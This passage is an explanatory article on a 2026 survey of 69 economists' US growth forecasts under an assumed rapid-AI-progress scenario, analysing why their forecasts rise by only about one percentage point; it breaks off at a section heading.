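# How economists' growth forecasts respond when they are told to assume rapid AI progress

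## What a conditional growth forecast is and how to judge its size

Forecasts about the economic effects of artificial intelligence usually mix two questions: how capable AI will become, and what a given level of capability would do to the economy. A conditional forecast isolates the second question by having the forecaster assume a level of capability and predict the economic result. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected such forecasts from 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. When the economists were not told to assume anything about AI progress, their median forecast for US economic growth was 2.5% a year. When they were told to assume that AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by the end of 2030, the median rose to 3.3% a year for 2025–2029 and 3.5% for 2045–2049.

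That is an increase of about one percentage point, which looks small given what the economists were told to assume. In their scenario, no freelance software engineer can outperform AI, automated researchers finish years of work in days, weeks or months, and robots can fix the plumbing in any home in the world. Whether one point is small in economic terms depends on what the forecasts measure and what counts as fast growth in a rich country.

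### What the forecasts measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the goods and services a country produces in a given period. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation, and "growth" here means its annual percentage change. Growth varies too much between quarters for a single quarter to be a good guide. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports annual rates of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second, 0.2% in the fourth, and 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Karger and colleagues asked about five-year stretches, which smooth out most of this variation. They divided GDP at the end of the stretch by GDP at the start, took the fifth root and subtracted one, which gives the constant annual rate that would have produced the same total growth.

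GDP can grow because people work more hours or because they produce more per hour. Labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, measures only the second. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. It rises when a firm gets more out of the workers and machines it has, but not merely because the firm buys more machines. The labour force participation rate is the share of the adult population that is working or looking for work.

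Under the supposition above, called the rapid scenario, the economists' median forecast of labour productivity growth for 2025–2029 rises from 2.0% to 3.2%. That is an increase of 1.2 points, compared with 0.8 for GDP growth. Much of the difference is probably due to people leaving work. The median forecast of the participation rate in 2030 is about 59% under the rapid scenario and 61% without it, and a workforce that much smaller after five years would lower GDP growth by roughly half a point a year. This estimate is rough because medians from separate questions need not add up and the productivity question excluded farms and general government. Still, anyone who looks only at GDP will underestimate how much these economists expect output per hour of work to rise.

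A median is the middle answer, with half the respondents above it and half below. For GDP growth, each economist also gave a low figure, with a 10% chance that growth would fall below it, and a high figure, with a 10% chance that growth would exceed it. The span between the two is an 80% interval. Karger and colleagues took the median of the low figures and the median of the high figures separately, so the interval they report for 2025–2029 under the rapid scenario, 1.2% to 5.5%, describes how unsure a typical economist is, not how much economists differ from one another. The spread of their best guesses shows how much they differ, and the middle half of those guesses lay between 2.9% and 4.5%.

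For 2045–2049, the interval widens to between 1.0% and 7.0%. Assuming rapid AI progress, a typical economist in the sample therefore sees about a one-in-ten chance that growth will be 7% or more, twice the median, and the same chance that it will be 1% or less.

### Supposing a scenario

An unconditional forecast reflects everything the respondent believes, including their uncertainty about how fast AI will progress. For a conditional forecast, the respondent instead assumes a particular scenario for AI progress. The growth response is the forecast under the rapid scenario minus the unconditional forecast. It is 0.8 percentage points for 2025–2029 and 1.0 for 2045–2049.

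Some arithmetic shows how the two kinds of forecast fit together. Karger and colleagues described a slow and a moderate scenario as well as the rapid one. The economists gave them average probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0% respectively, and their median growth forecasts for 2025–2029 were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. Weighting each growth rate by its probability gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5,

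which is the unconditional median. Medians do not have to average out like this, but the match suggests that the economists as a group answered consistently.

The same arithmetic shows that the unconditional forecast of 2.5% already reflects a good deal of AI progress. The rapid-scenario forecast is 0.8 points above the unconditional forecast, but 1.3 points above the slow-scenario forecast. Economists give the rapid scenario only a 14% chance, but that probability doesn't enter the conditional forecast, so it can't explain the small response. An economist who gave the rapid scenario a 1% chance could still forecast 15% growth under it.

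The scenarios that the economists were told to assume describe capability, meaning what AI systems can do, but leave open how far firms and households adopt them. A capability counted as achieved if some AI system could do the task about as reliably as a human professional, at a computing cost no higher than the professional's 2025 salary for the same time. Karger and colleagues told respondents that regulation, social norms or slow integration might still keep such systems out of use. An economist could therefore accept the rapid scenario in full and still assume that hospitals would take twenty years to adopt the robots.

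A growth forecast that assumes rapid AI progress can reflect more than the growth that AI would cause. Karger and colleagues point out that worlds with rapid progress probably differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways too, and a conditional forecast includes those differences.

The nearer growth question runs from the beginning of 2025 to the beginning of 2030, but the rapid scenario describes the *end* of 2030, so the five-year window closes before the scenario has fully arrived. Even if growth jumped to 7% in the fifth year after four years at 2.5%, the average would be only about 3.4%, close to the median economist's forecast of 3.3%. That forecast is therefore fairly easy to reconcile with an expectation of dramatic effects. The 3.5% forecast for 2045–2049 is harder to explain, because by then the economy would have had about fifteen years to make use of AI.

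### How much one percentage point is

The unconditional forecast is close to the US growth rate in 2021–2025, which averaged 2.39% a year. It is not pessimistic compared with the typical forecast by government agencies and private forecasters, which Karger and colleagues put at 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Growth has averaged 3.1% since 1947, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), and it averaged 4.06% during the post-war boom of 1951–1973.

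On that scale, growth in the rapid scenario falls between the long average and the boom. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey it helped run, gives 1992–2001 as the last ten-year period with growth above 3.5%. The comparison with the boom probably makes the forecast look smaller than it is, because the American population grew faster in the 1950s and 1960s than it does now, and population growth accounted for part of the 4.06%. Karger and colleagues note that growth per person in the rapid scenario could be meaningfully higher than it was in the boom.

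Compounding also makes an extra percentage point of annual growth matter more over time. An economy growing at 2.5% a year doubles in 28 years, while one growing at 3.5% doubles in 20. Karger and colleagues extended the forecasts to 2050, filling in the years between the two five-year windows with a straight line. This gave a US economy of $54.7 trillion under the rapid scenario and $43.7 trillion without it. The difference is 25%, about as much as the economy has grown since 2016.

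Some technologists have suggested much higher figures. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote of "30%/year and beyond" in his essay *Situational Awareness*. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* collects both. Davidson (2021), *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, also uses 30% as the threshold for "explosive growth", but applies it to world output rather than US output.

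| Annual growth | What the rate describes | Years for the economy to double |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | US average, 2021–2025 | 29 |
| 2.5% | Economists' unconditional forecast | 28 |
| 3.5% | Economists' forecast for 2045–2049, rapid scenario | 20 |
| 4.06% | US average, 1951–1973 | 17 |
| 10% | Lower end of Amodei's range | 7 |
| 15% | Upper end of Amodei's range | 5 |
| 30% | Aschenbrenner's figure and Davidson's threshold | less than 3 |

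Double-digit growth has occurred many times in countries catching up with richer ones, as one side of the debate in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* observed. Those countries could borrow technology that already existed elsewhere, but the United States mostly has to wait for new technology to be invented.

One point can also be compared with what economists expect AI to add when they are not told to assume rapid progress. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects published estimates, which range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points a year. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whose estimate is near the bottom, expected AI to affect only 4.6% of tasks within ten years. The bank Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could add just under 1.5 points a year to US labour productivity growth for a decade. That estimate leaves out robots, yet it is slightly higher than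 the 1.2 points that the median economist in the 2026 survey added to productivity growth for a world where robots outdo people at most physical work. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Goldman's decade begins only after businesses have widely adopted the technology, while the 2026 survey left adoption for each respondent to judge. It is unclear how much this difference explains why Goldman's figure is higher.

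### Three explanations

*Bottlenecks.* Economists may forecast modest growth because they expect bottlenecks, and they may be right. A bottleneck is a task, input or institution that AI does not speed up and that therefore limits total output. Charles Jones calls these "weak links" in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. As Conversable Economist (2026) summarises his argument, because of weak links, even very rapid gains in AI capability may add only modestly to growth in the medium term. If this explains the survey result, economists who fully accept the premise of rapid AI progress should still forecast modest growth, and they should be able to name the bottlenecks they expect.

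Respondents may have shown premise resistance, answering as if the question had stated a weaker scenario. People find it hard to reason inside a world they consider far-fetched, and an economist who gives the rapid scenario a 10% chance may drift back towards the moderate one without noticing. If so, their written explanations should assume less capable AI than the scenario states, not just slow adoption. "Firms will be slow to buy the robots" describes a bottleneck that is consistent with the premise, while "The robots won't be that good by 2030" contradicts it. Karger and colleagues found that some respondents did depart from the text, most often by assuming faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics, but doubt that this affected the results much. Premise resistance would also mean that economists who already think rapid progress is likely should give noticeably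 higher conditional forecasts than their colleagues, because they have the least reason to resist the premise.

*Anchoring* means staying too close to a number already in view. The forecasting page displayed past growth rates prominently next to the question, and Karger and colleagues say respondents may have relied on them too heavily. If anchoring explains the result, answers should move when researchers change or remove the historical figures.

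A test of anchoring has to vary what respondents see, because a forecast near the historical rate can also come from weighing the evidence. Jones puts US growth per person at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, and Davidson likewise describes growth per person in the leading economies as constant over that time. (Total US GDP has grown faster, averaging 3.1% a year since 1947, mostly because of population growth.) Electricity, cars and computers all arrived during those 150 years. A forecaster who gives this record a lot of weight is using evidence, whether or not the weight is right, and would presumably give much the same answer without seeing a chart. An anchored forecaster would not, though both might answer 3.5% when shown one.

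All three can operate together, even in one person. An economist might start from the 2.4% on the chart, add something for AI, and assume without saying so that robots will lag behind software. Physical work would then limit output, so the written explanation would mention a bottleneck. That bottleneck would be sensible given the assumption, but it would be there only because the economist dropped part of the premise. Starting from 2.4% may also have held the final number down.

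## The 2026 survey of economists

Telling these explanations apart first requires knowing who answered the survey, what they had to assume, and which years their forecasts cover. Some of these details make the small growth response more convincing, while others point to reasons for it that have little to do with what economists think about AI.

### Who answered

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3%) finished the questionnaire. Ninety of the 147 were economists, and 69 of those met the researchers' criteria. The criteria were a doctorate in economics or a related field, a job as an economist with an organisation based in the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), and either 300 citations or a post at one of the 100 top-ranked economics institutions.

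Karger and colleagues call the respondents "leading economists" in their summary of the results, which overstates their prominence. The respondents are qualified researchers in relevant fields, but few are among the profession's biggest names. The survey team had hoped to recruit 50 economists who write about AI, 50 who study growth and technological change, and 50 famous ones, such as Nobel laureates, but got 24, 43 and 2 respectively. About 63% of the sample had never published in one of the five most prestigious economics journals, compared with 44% of everyone on the invitation list.

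Three other groups answered the same questions. The "AI experts" are 27 people who work at companies developing or applying the most advanced AI models and 25 who research AI policy at think tanks. The 38 "superforecasters" have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments. The last group is 401 members of the American public.

The questionnaire took about eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour for five to ten hours of work, and ten of them could win $500 for the best written explanations. No payment depended on accuracy, which would have been hard to reward for a forecast about 2050. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the results, given how long experts spent on the survey. But someone who spends a working day forecasting the effects of AI probably finds the subject more important than the average economist does. If this biases the sample, it is probably towards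 larger effects.

The sample also differed from the invitation list in experience and location. Only 26% of respondents had more than 20 years of experience, compared with 57% of the list, and 35% worked in North America, compared with 55%. Karger and colleagues therefore weighted the responses so that the sample matched the list on experience and continent. The most heavily weighted economist counts about four times as much as the average one, and the most lightly weighted about a third as much. The median is the answer with half of the total weight on either side.

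The paper describes the effect of the weights on the growth forecasts as small to moderate. The unconditional forecasts are 2.5% with or without weights. Under the rapid scenario, weighting lowers the median forecast from 3.5% to 3.3% for 2025–2029 and from 4.0% to 3.5% for 2045–2049. The gap between the rapid-scenario and unconditional forecasts for 2045–2049 is therefore 1.0 points with weights and 1.5 without. More experienced and North American economists, who were underrepresented in the sample, apparently expect less growth from rapid AI progress. The difference may also reflect only a handful of people, because with 64 answers, many of them presumably round numbers, a median can jump by half a point when a few respondents count for more. The 95% confidence interval for the weighted 2045–2049 median runs from 3.0% to 4.0%, so the data can't really distinguish it from the unweighted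 median.

The researchers also looked for inconsistent answers, such as an unconditional forecast higher than the same person's forecast under every scenario. They emailed these experts and invited them to review their answers, but told them they didn't have to change anything. Some of the checks could have nudged people towards the consensus, because they picked out forecasts that moved in the opposite direction from more than 85% of the other answers. The effect on the results was small. The rapid-scenario median for 2025–2029 fell from 3.5% before the checks to 3.3% afterwards, and the median for the later period did not change.

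In a later part of the questionnaire, the economists forecast growth again, assuming both rapid AI progress and that the government would adopt none of six proposed policies. Their median forecasts were 3.0% for 2025–2029 and 3.3% for 2045–2049. The extra assumption could account for some of the difference from their first answers, but the two sets are close enough to suggest that the modest forecasts were not peculiar to one question.

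### What the economists had to assume

Karger and colleagues described AI at the end of 2030 in three scenarios, each with examples from research, office work, creative work and robotics.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's, but few new solutions to hard problems | Automated laboratories with human assistants quickly improve solar cells or fusion components | Years of research take days, weeks or months and produce, for example, bespoke cancer cures |
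| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take an experienced person eight hours | AI can do almost all of those that take up to five days | No human can outperform AI |
| Customer service | AI working alongside staff resolves most complaints | A company could replace nearly all its staff | No human can outperform AI, and the same goes for paralegals and bookkeepers |
| Novels | Need heavy rewriting by a person | Publishable after normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer or Booker Prize |
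| Driving | No car can drive itself everywhere | Robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can | Robotaxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the dishes in any American home as fast as most people | Do the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world, faster than most people |
| Factory robots | Repeat specific precise tasks | Switch tasks without much reprogramming | Do the full range of tasks, including the most dexterous |

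The rapid scenario is a strong assumption, but an economist could take it literally and still have a lot of room to forecast low growth.

One reason is cost. The cost limit, a professional's salary, covered only computing costs, not the price of the robot. An economist could imagine a robot that fixes any sink but costs as much as a house without contradicting the scenario. The limit is also only an upper bound, so AI work could cost nearly as much as human work. Firms would then save little by switching, and most of the gain would have to come from having many more workers. The scenario doesn't give the number of AI workers that the available chips and electricity could support.

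The way the researchers defined the scenarios' probabilities may also have affected the growth forecasts. They asked respondents to imagine a panel of experts at the end of 2030 choosing which of three descriptions best matched the world. The average economist gave a 14.0% chance that "rapid" would be the most common choice. But the panel might choose "rapid" for a world that falls somewhat short of that description, as long as "moderate" fit even less well. An economist who carried this reading over to the growth question could accept the premise and still assume weaker AI than the text describes. Karger and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that one respondent might picture progress just past the border between moderate and rapid while another might picture progress far beyond it.

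The scenarios left adoption open, but the economists' answers to a separate question give some idea of what they assumed. The researchers asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist, which by one estimate was about 3% in late 2024. Under the rapid scenario, the median forecast was 24% for the beginning of 2030 and 62% for the beginning of 2050. Without that assumption, the forecasts were 10% and 40%. Under the rapid scenario, then, the typical economist expects people to do about three-quarters of their work without generative AI only about a year before the scenario has AI outdoing every bookkeeper and programmer. Work that AI takes over completely would drop out of this measure, so it understates adoption somewhat. Such slow adoption is an assumption about firms and workers, which the instructions explicitly allowed.

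The scenarios also stop at the end of 2030, so for the 2045–2049 forecast, each economist had to decide what AI would be like fifteen years later. This could shrink the growth response even without bottlenecks. An economist who expects AI to reach the rapid scenario's level by 2040 even after slow progress until 2030 might forecast similar growth in both scenarios. However, the median slow-scenario forecast is 2.0% for both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. It should be higher for the later period if many economists had reasoned this way and also expected such AI to raise growth a lot.

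### The forecasts

The table gives the economists' median forecasts. GDP, productivity and TFP figures are annual growth rates over five years, while participation is a level at the start of the year.

| | Unconditional | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Labour productivity growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
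| Labour productivity growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| TFP growth, 2025–2029 | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| TFP growth, 2045–2049 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 61.0% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |

Some published figures differ slightly from these. The charts by Karger and colleagues show participation in 2030 at 59.1% under the rapid scenario, because they leave out anyone with a missing answer. The abstract gives rapid-scenario growth of "around 4%", which matches the median for economists and AI experts combined. The paper first appeared in March 2026, but the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago now lists it under May 2026, with the same figures in the abstract.

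When economists assume rapid AI progress, the top of their range of growth forecasts rises more than the bottom. For 2025–2029, the low end of the typical economist's 80% interval rises from 1.0% to 1.2%, and the high end from 4.0% to 5.5%. For 2045–2049, the low end rises from 0.4% to 1.0%, and the high end from 5.0% to 7.0%. The median forecast rises by about one point, but the typical economist still considers a weak economy possible.

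The economists also disagreed with each other. Of the 66 whose forecasts for 2025–2029 the researchers used, 16 predicted growth of at least 5% under the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' probability distributions into one that reflects both their uncertainty and their disagreement. For 2045–2049 under the rapid scenario, the combined distribution has a 10% chance of growth above 8.4%. The economists as a group therefore take double-digit growth seriously, though few would make it their best guess.

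The other groups expected more from rapid progress than the economists did. In the next table, the figures in brackets are the 80% intervals.

| Group | Unconditional, 2025–2029 | Rapid, 2025–2029 | Unconditional, 2045–2049 | Rapid, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% (1.2–5.5) | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% (2.2–6.5) | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% (2.0–6.0) | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0) |
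| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% (2.0–6.0) | 3.0% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1) |

For 2025–2029 the groups are close together, so a growth response of about one point is not unique to economists. For 2045–2049 the AI experts' response is 2.3 points, more than twice the economists'. A quarter of the AI experts forecast growth of 10% or more in those years, while three-quarters of the economists forecast 4.5% or less. The superforecasters, who have no professional stake in either AI or economics, are closer to the economists. But even the median AI expert forecasts only about half the low end of Amodei's 10–15% range, so whatever keeps the forecasts low also affects many people who work on AI.

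The size of the growth response also depends on what the rapid scenario is compared with. Karger and colleagues collected nine other forecasts of US growth for 2025–2029 from government agencies, banks and other bodies. Eight are between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the White House budget office's is 2.8%. The economists' forecast for the *slow* scenario, 2.0%, is in the middle of those eight, so most official forecasters seem to assume something like slow AI progress, or not to count on AI for much extra growth. The economists' rapid-scenario forecast for 2025–2029 is about 1.3 points higher than those eight. For the late 2040s, it is about two points higher than the only two comparable forecasts, 1.3% and 1.6%. The growth response of one point is therefore small partly because economists had already raised their unconditional forecast.

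### Why the unconditional forecast says little about the rapid scenario

The weighted average of the scenario forecasts for 2025–2029, about 2.5%, comes almost entirely from the slow and moderate scenarios. Without the rapid scenario, and with the other two probabilities scaled up to add to one, the result is

(0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6) ÷ 0.860 ≈ 2.3.

The chance of rapid progress adds less than 0.15 percentage points to the weighted average growth forecast. If the economists had forecast 10% growth under the rapid scenario instead of 3.3%, the weighted average would have been 3.4%.

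The economists could have had growth of around 10% in mind for the rapid scenario without giving a much higher unconditional forecast, because the researchers asked for the 50th percentile, not the average. Suppose an economist gives the rapid scenario a 14% chance and is sure that it would bring faster growth than the other two. The 50th percentile of the overall forecast is then the 58th percentile of the remaining 86%, since 0.50 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 0.58. With the typical economist's degree of uncertainty, that is about 2.6%, whether the rapid scenario means growth of 10% or 30%.

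The 90th percentile of the unconditional forecast is better evidence of how economists view the rapid scenario than the central forecast is. An economist who gave a 14% chance to a world of roughly 10% growth should put that percentile far above 4%, but the median economist put it at 4.0%. This fits with a modest view of growth in the rapid scenario. The central forecast, which is near the historical average, would have been much the same even if economists had expected explosive growth in that scenario.

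### Output per hour, output and work

For 2025–2029, the response is smaller in GDP (0.8 points) than in labour productivity (1.2), and lower employment more than explains the difference. The median participation forecast is 59.3% under rapid progress rather than 61.0%, which makes the labour force 2.8% smaller and takes about 0.6 points off annual growth over five years. The economists also expect unemployment of 6% rather than 5%, which takes off another 0.2 points. Subtracting both from the productivity response leaves 0.4 points for GDP, half of the response they gave.

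This arithmetic works much less well for the late 2040s, when the productivity response is 1.5 points and the GDP response is 1.0. Between 2030 and 2050, participation falls from 59.3% to 55.0% under the rapid scenario and from 61.0% to 58.3% otherwise. If the declines are steady, the labour force shrinks only about 0.15 points a year faster under the rapid scenario, so the GDP response should be nearly 1.4 points. The shortfall may arise because the productivity question left out general government, where output per hour may grow more slowly, but correcting for that would make the figures for 2025–2029 fit even worse. Medians from separate questions need not add up, and not exactly the same economists answered each question, so the sums are useful for checking the direction of an effect but can't explain differences of a few tenths of a point.

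Total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for 0.8 points of the 1.2-point productivity response for 2025–2029, and more capital per hour and workers' skills account for the other 0.4. For 2045–2049 the split is 1.0 and 0.5. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that the information technology boom of the late 1990s raised annual TFP growth by about 0.65 points, so the economists expect rapid AI progress to add more to TFP growth than that boom did. The rapid-scenario forecast for 2025–2029 is TFP growth of around 2% a year, the same rate that Karger and colleagues' summary gives for the period after the Second World War. The economists' response looks less cautious in TFP than in GDP.

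The fall in participation is also large by historical standards. The annual rate was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs. But a good part of the decline is unrelated to AI. To separate out AI's effect, Karger and colleagues compare the rapid and slow scenarios, starting from a rate of 62% in February 2026. Participation falls by 7.0 points by 2050 under the rapid scenario and by 2.8 points under the slow one, where ageing and other long-running trends presumably cause most of the decline. The 4.2-point difference, applied to an adult population of about 270 million, comes to 11 million people, which they round to 10 million. Like the growth response, this figure may include more than the effect of AI.

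The forecasts of where the remaining workers will be employed are more surprising. Under the rapid scenario, the median economist expects information, finance, and professional and business services to employ 20% of the labour force in 2050, almost exactly their share in 2025. Care and service industries, which include shops, transport, schools and hospitals, grow from 46% to 57%. In this scenario, AI has by then been better than any human paralegal or bookkeeper for two decades and robots have been better than most people at household chores. Economists might have good reasons to expect people to keep those jobs, such as customers who prefer human staff and laws that require them. They might also have answered for a milder scenario than the one they were given, and the employment figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

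### The missing years

The first forecast period ends nearly a year before the rapid scenario's capabilities have to exist. Forecasts for that period can therefore reflect only the lead-up to the scenario, meaning investment and the use of less advanced systems.

Progress toward the 2030 level of AI had less than five years to affect growth, because most of the first year was already over when the survey opened in October 2025. If growth in 2025 is the same with and without rapid progress, growth must average about 1.0 points higher over the other four years to raise the five-year average by 0.8 points. That is still modest, but it is about as much as the same economists expect for the late 2040s.

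The gap from 2030 to 2045 is a bigger problem. Nobody forecast growth for those fifteen years, when the effect might be largest. Karger and colleagues drew a straight line across the gap, which implies growth of about 3.4% a year under the rapid scenario. New technology often raises the *level* of output once, as firms adopt it, and growth then returns closer to normal. Some economists expect the same of AI unless it also speeds up the discovery of new ideas.

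Suppose that growth reached 10% a year from 2031 to 2035 and otherwise followed the straight line. Both survey answers would be exactly the same, 3.3% and 3.5%. But the economy would be about 36% larger from 2035 onwards, because

(1.10 ÷ 1.034)⁵ ≈ 1.36.

GDP in 2050 would be about $75 trillion, not the $54.7 trillion the researchers calculated. An economist who expected this would count as having a growth response of one point.

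A question about household income offers a partial check on whether any of the economists expected an earlier burst of growth, because the level of income in 2050 would include its effect. Under the rapid scenario, their median forecast for the middle American household's income, adjusted for inflation, was $87,000 at the beginning of 2030 and $100,000 at the beginning of 2050, a rise of 15%. On the straight-line projection, GDP nearly doubles over the same period. An earlier burst would make GDP grow even more, and almost none of the gain could reach the middle household if the income forecast were right.

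This counts against a hidden boom, but not very strongly. Economists expect rapid progress to make the country more unequal, so some could have imagined a boom that mostly enriched people at the top. The income forecasts also fit poorly with the growth forecasts even without rapid progress, with the middle household's income rising by 11% between 2030 and 2050 while GDP rises by more than 60%. Perhaps respondents chose a plausible dollar figure without working out what twenty years of growth would imply. If so, their income forecasts would not reflect a boom even if they expected one. Asking about the size of the economy in 2045, instead of its growth rate afterwards, would have shown whether they did.

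## The reasons economists gave for their numbers

An economist who forecast 3.5% growth may have expected slow adoption, pictured weaker AI than the scenario describes, or thought the boom would be over by 2045. Respondents' written explanations are the most direct evidence of what they had in mind. In most of the published explanations, respondents accept the rapid scenario and give reasons why growth would stay moderate anyway. Some also seem to have expected the fastest growth to end before the late 2040s, which would partly explain their low forecasts for those years.

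### How the researchers collected and coded the explanations

Karger and colleagues had one language model extract the main reasons from the texts on GDP, TFP, labour force participation and wealth inequality. They checked and adjusted its list by hand, and a second model then tagged every mention of each reason. For GDP, the economists' most common themes were

- productivity gains from AI
- historical growth trends
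- delays in adopting AI and reorganising firms around it
- economic and political headwinds
- extreme outcomes under rapid progress
- an ageing population and a limited workforce.

The paper doesn't give the number of economists who mentioned each theme.

Counting mentions has other weaknesses. Respondents typically wrote one text about GDP for both periods and every scenario, so a tagged reason may apply only to the unconditional forecast, not the rapid one. One economist, for example, wrote "Power plants and robots need to be built first" to explain an unconditional forecast. People also don't always know where their numbers come from, so an economist whose forecast stayed close to the 2.4% on the chart might sincerely cite electrification as the reason. The $500 prizes rewarded good arguments, which gave economists little incentive to say they had started from the chart.

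The paper prints nine of the GDP texts in full, five by economists and four by superforecasters. A language model scored the texts for argument quality, clarity, comprehension and evidence. The researchers grouped people by whether their unconditional forecasts were high, middling or low, and took the three highest-scoring texts from each group, leaving out any that detection software flagged as mostly AI-written. The printed texts therefore show what kinds of reasoning occurred, but not how common each kind was. They are also likely to understate how much people resisted the premise, because scoring for comprehension probably kept out people who had misread the scenario.

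The table sorts the main reasons by whether an economist who fully accepted the rapid scenario could give them, and by whether the reasons could explain why forecast growth rises so little under that scenario.

| Reason | Fits the rapid scenario? | Could explain a small growth response? |
|---|---|---|
| Firms adopt AI slowly | Yes | Yes, especially for 2025–2029 |
| Power, chips or robots are scarce | Yes | Yes, while the shortages last |
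| Ageing, trade wars, less immigration | Yes | Only if they do more harm under rapid AI progress |
| The boom ends before 2045 | Yes | Yes, for 2045–2049 |
| AI reaches a similar level by 2050 in every scenario | Yes | Yes, for 2045–2049 |
| Rich countries have never grown that fast | Yes | Yes |
| War, catastrophe or unrest | Yes | Yes, if it is likely enough |
| People stop working | Yes | Only if AI doesn't take over their work |
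| Robots lag behind software | No | Yes |

### Slow adoption and scarce power

Economists who expected only modest growth from powerful AI most often cited slow and uneven adoption. One noted that the median manufacturing company took 50 years to switch to electricity. This economist expected AI to spread faster, but still thought that reorganising firms and getting past regulation would take time, and forecast 4% growth for 2025–2029 under the rapid scenario. Another said that inventions usually take two to four decades to affect productivity, but expected AI to be quicker because most firms can use it through the cloud and need little new infrastructure.

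Delays like these explain the forecasts for 2025–2029 better than those for 2045–2049. If a delay of two to four decades starts in 2030, the gains come between 2050 and 2070, after the last forecast period. If it starts with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, they come between 2042 and 2062, so growth should be faster in the late 2040s. An economist who expects AI to spread faster than electricity did needs another reason to forecast only 3.5% growth for those years.

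Economists could also expect shortages of equipment to limit growth without contradicting the scenario, which describes what AI systems can do but not how many there are. In their summary of the survey, Karger and colleagues report that some economists saw energy, chips and the time it takes to build data centres as limits on growth. Power plants and robot factories also take years to build.

In explaining their TFP forecasts, several forecasters pointed out that data centres and power plants count as capital, so the output gained by building more of them doesn't raise TFP. This is a good reason to forecast low TFP growth, but not low GDP growth, since building a data centre adds to GDP.

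### Headwinds that cancel out

Economists also mentioned trade wars, climate change, an ageing population and falling immigration. *Groupthink*, a linguist's blog post about the survey, objects that the paper conflates factors that might offset the gains from AI, such as trade wars and ageing, with factors that limit how much AI anyone can deploy, such as chip shortages.

If ageing takes half a point off growth whatever happens with AI, it lowers the rapid-scenario forecast and the unconditional forecast equally, so the growth response, which is the difference between them, stays the same. Headwinds can shrink the response only if they lower growth more when AI progress is rapid. Ageing might well lower it less, because robots could fill in for missing workers. One economist expected this to happen in care work, where demand is rising and many workers are immigrants.

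Karger and colleagues found that respondents with low unconditional forecasts were more likely to mention economic and political headwinds, which makes sense if headwinds mainly explain why growth is low in general. Headwinds are among the most common reasons in the survey, but they do little to explain why assuming rapid AI progress adds only about one point to growth forecasts.

### A boom that ends before 2045

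The paper prints five economists' explanations of their GDP forecasts. Three of the five expected that, by the late 2040s, growth would have slowed again or the main gains would have arrived.

One economist forecast growth of 3.5% for 2045–2049 under the rapid scenario, the same as the median economist, and 3% under the other two. This economist explained that AI raises growth most while industries are adopting it, and that growth falls back afterwards. If industries adopted AI from 2040 to 2045, growth over the next five years would probably be much lower than if they adopted it later. Another expected little difference between the scenarios because by 2050 "the level effect of AI would have mostly worked out". The third compared rapid AI progress to the spread of personal computers and the move of business online, with high growth at first and lower growth later.

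Someone who reasons this way could forecast low growth for 2045–2049 and still expect a large total effect. The survey did not cover the years 2030–2045, so there is no way to tell how large a boom these economists had in mind. The comparison with personal computers suggests that at least one of them was thinking of a fairly ordinary one.

A related reason is that the scenarios may converge. The economist with the highest unconditional forecast among the printed texts, 4% for 2025–2029, expected AI to reach the level of the rapid scenario by 2050 in every case and was unsure only about when. Assuming rapid progress by 2030 would therefore add little to that economist's forecast, although the low median forecast for the slow scenario suggests that this view isn't typical.

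### Appeals to historical growth

Historical trends were among the reasons economists gave most often for their GDP and TFP forecasts. Superforecasters relied on these trends even more, and were the only group to give them as the main reason. Some economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. One wrote that "radical jumps in growth rates are unlikely" but gave no reason specific to AI.

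Several forecasters started from a baseline growth rate and added to it. One economist took 2% as the rate without much help from AI, then raised it to 3% for moderate progress and 4% for rapid progress. A superforecaster also started from 2% and added 1, 1.5 and 3 percentage points to annual growth for the three scenarios. The extent of anchoring is unclear from these explanations because they don't show why each forecaster chose that baseline.

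### Conflict, catastrophe and leisure

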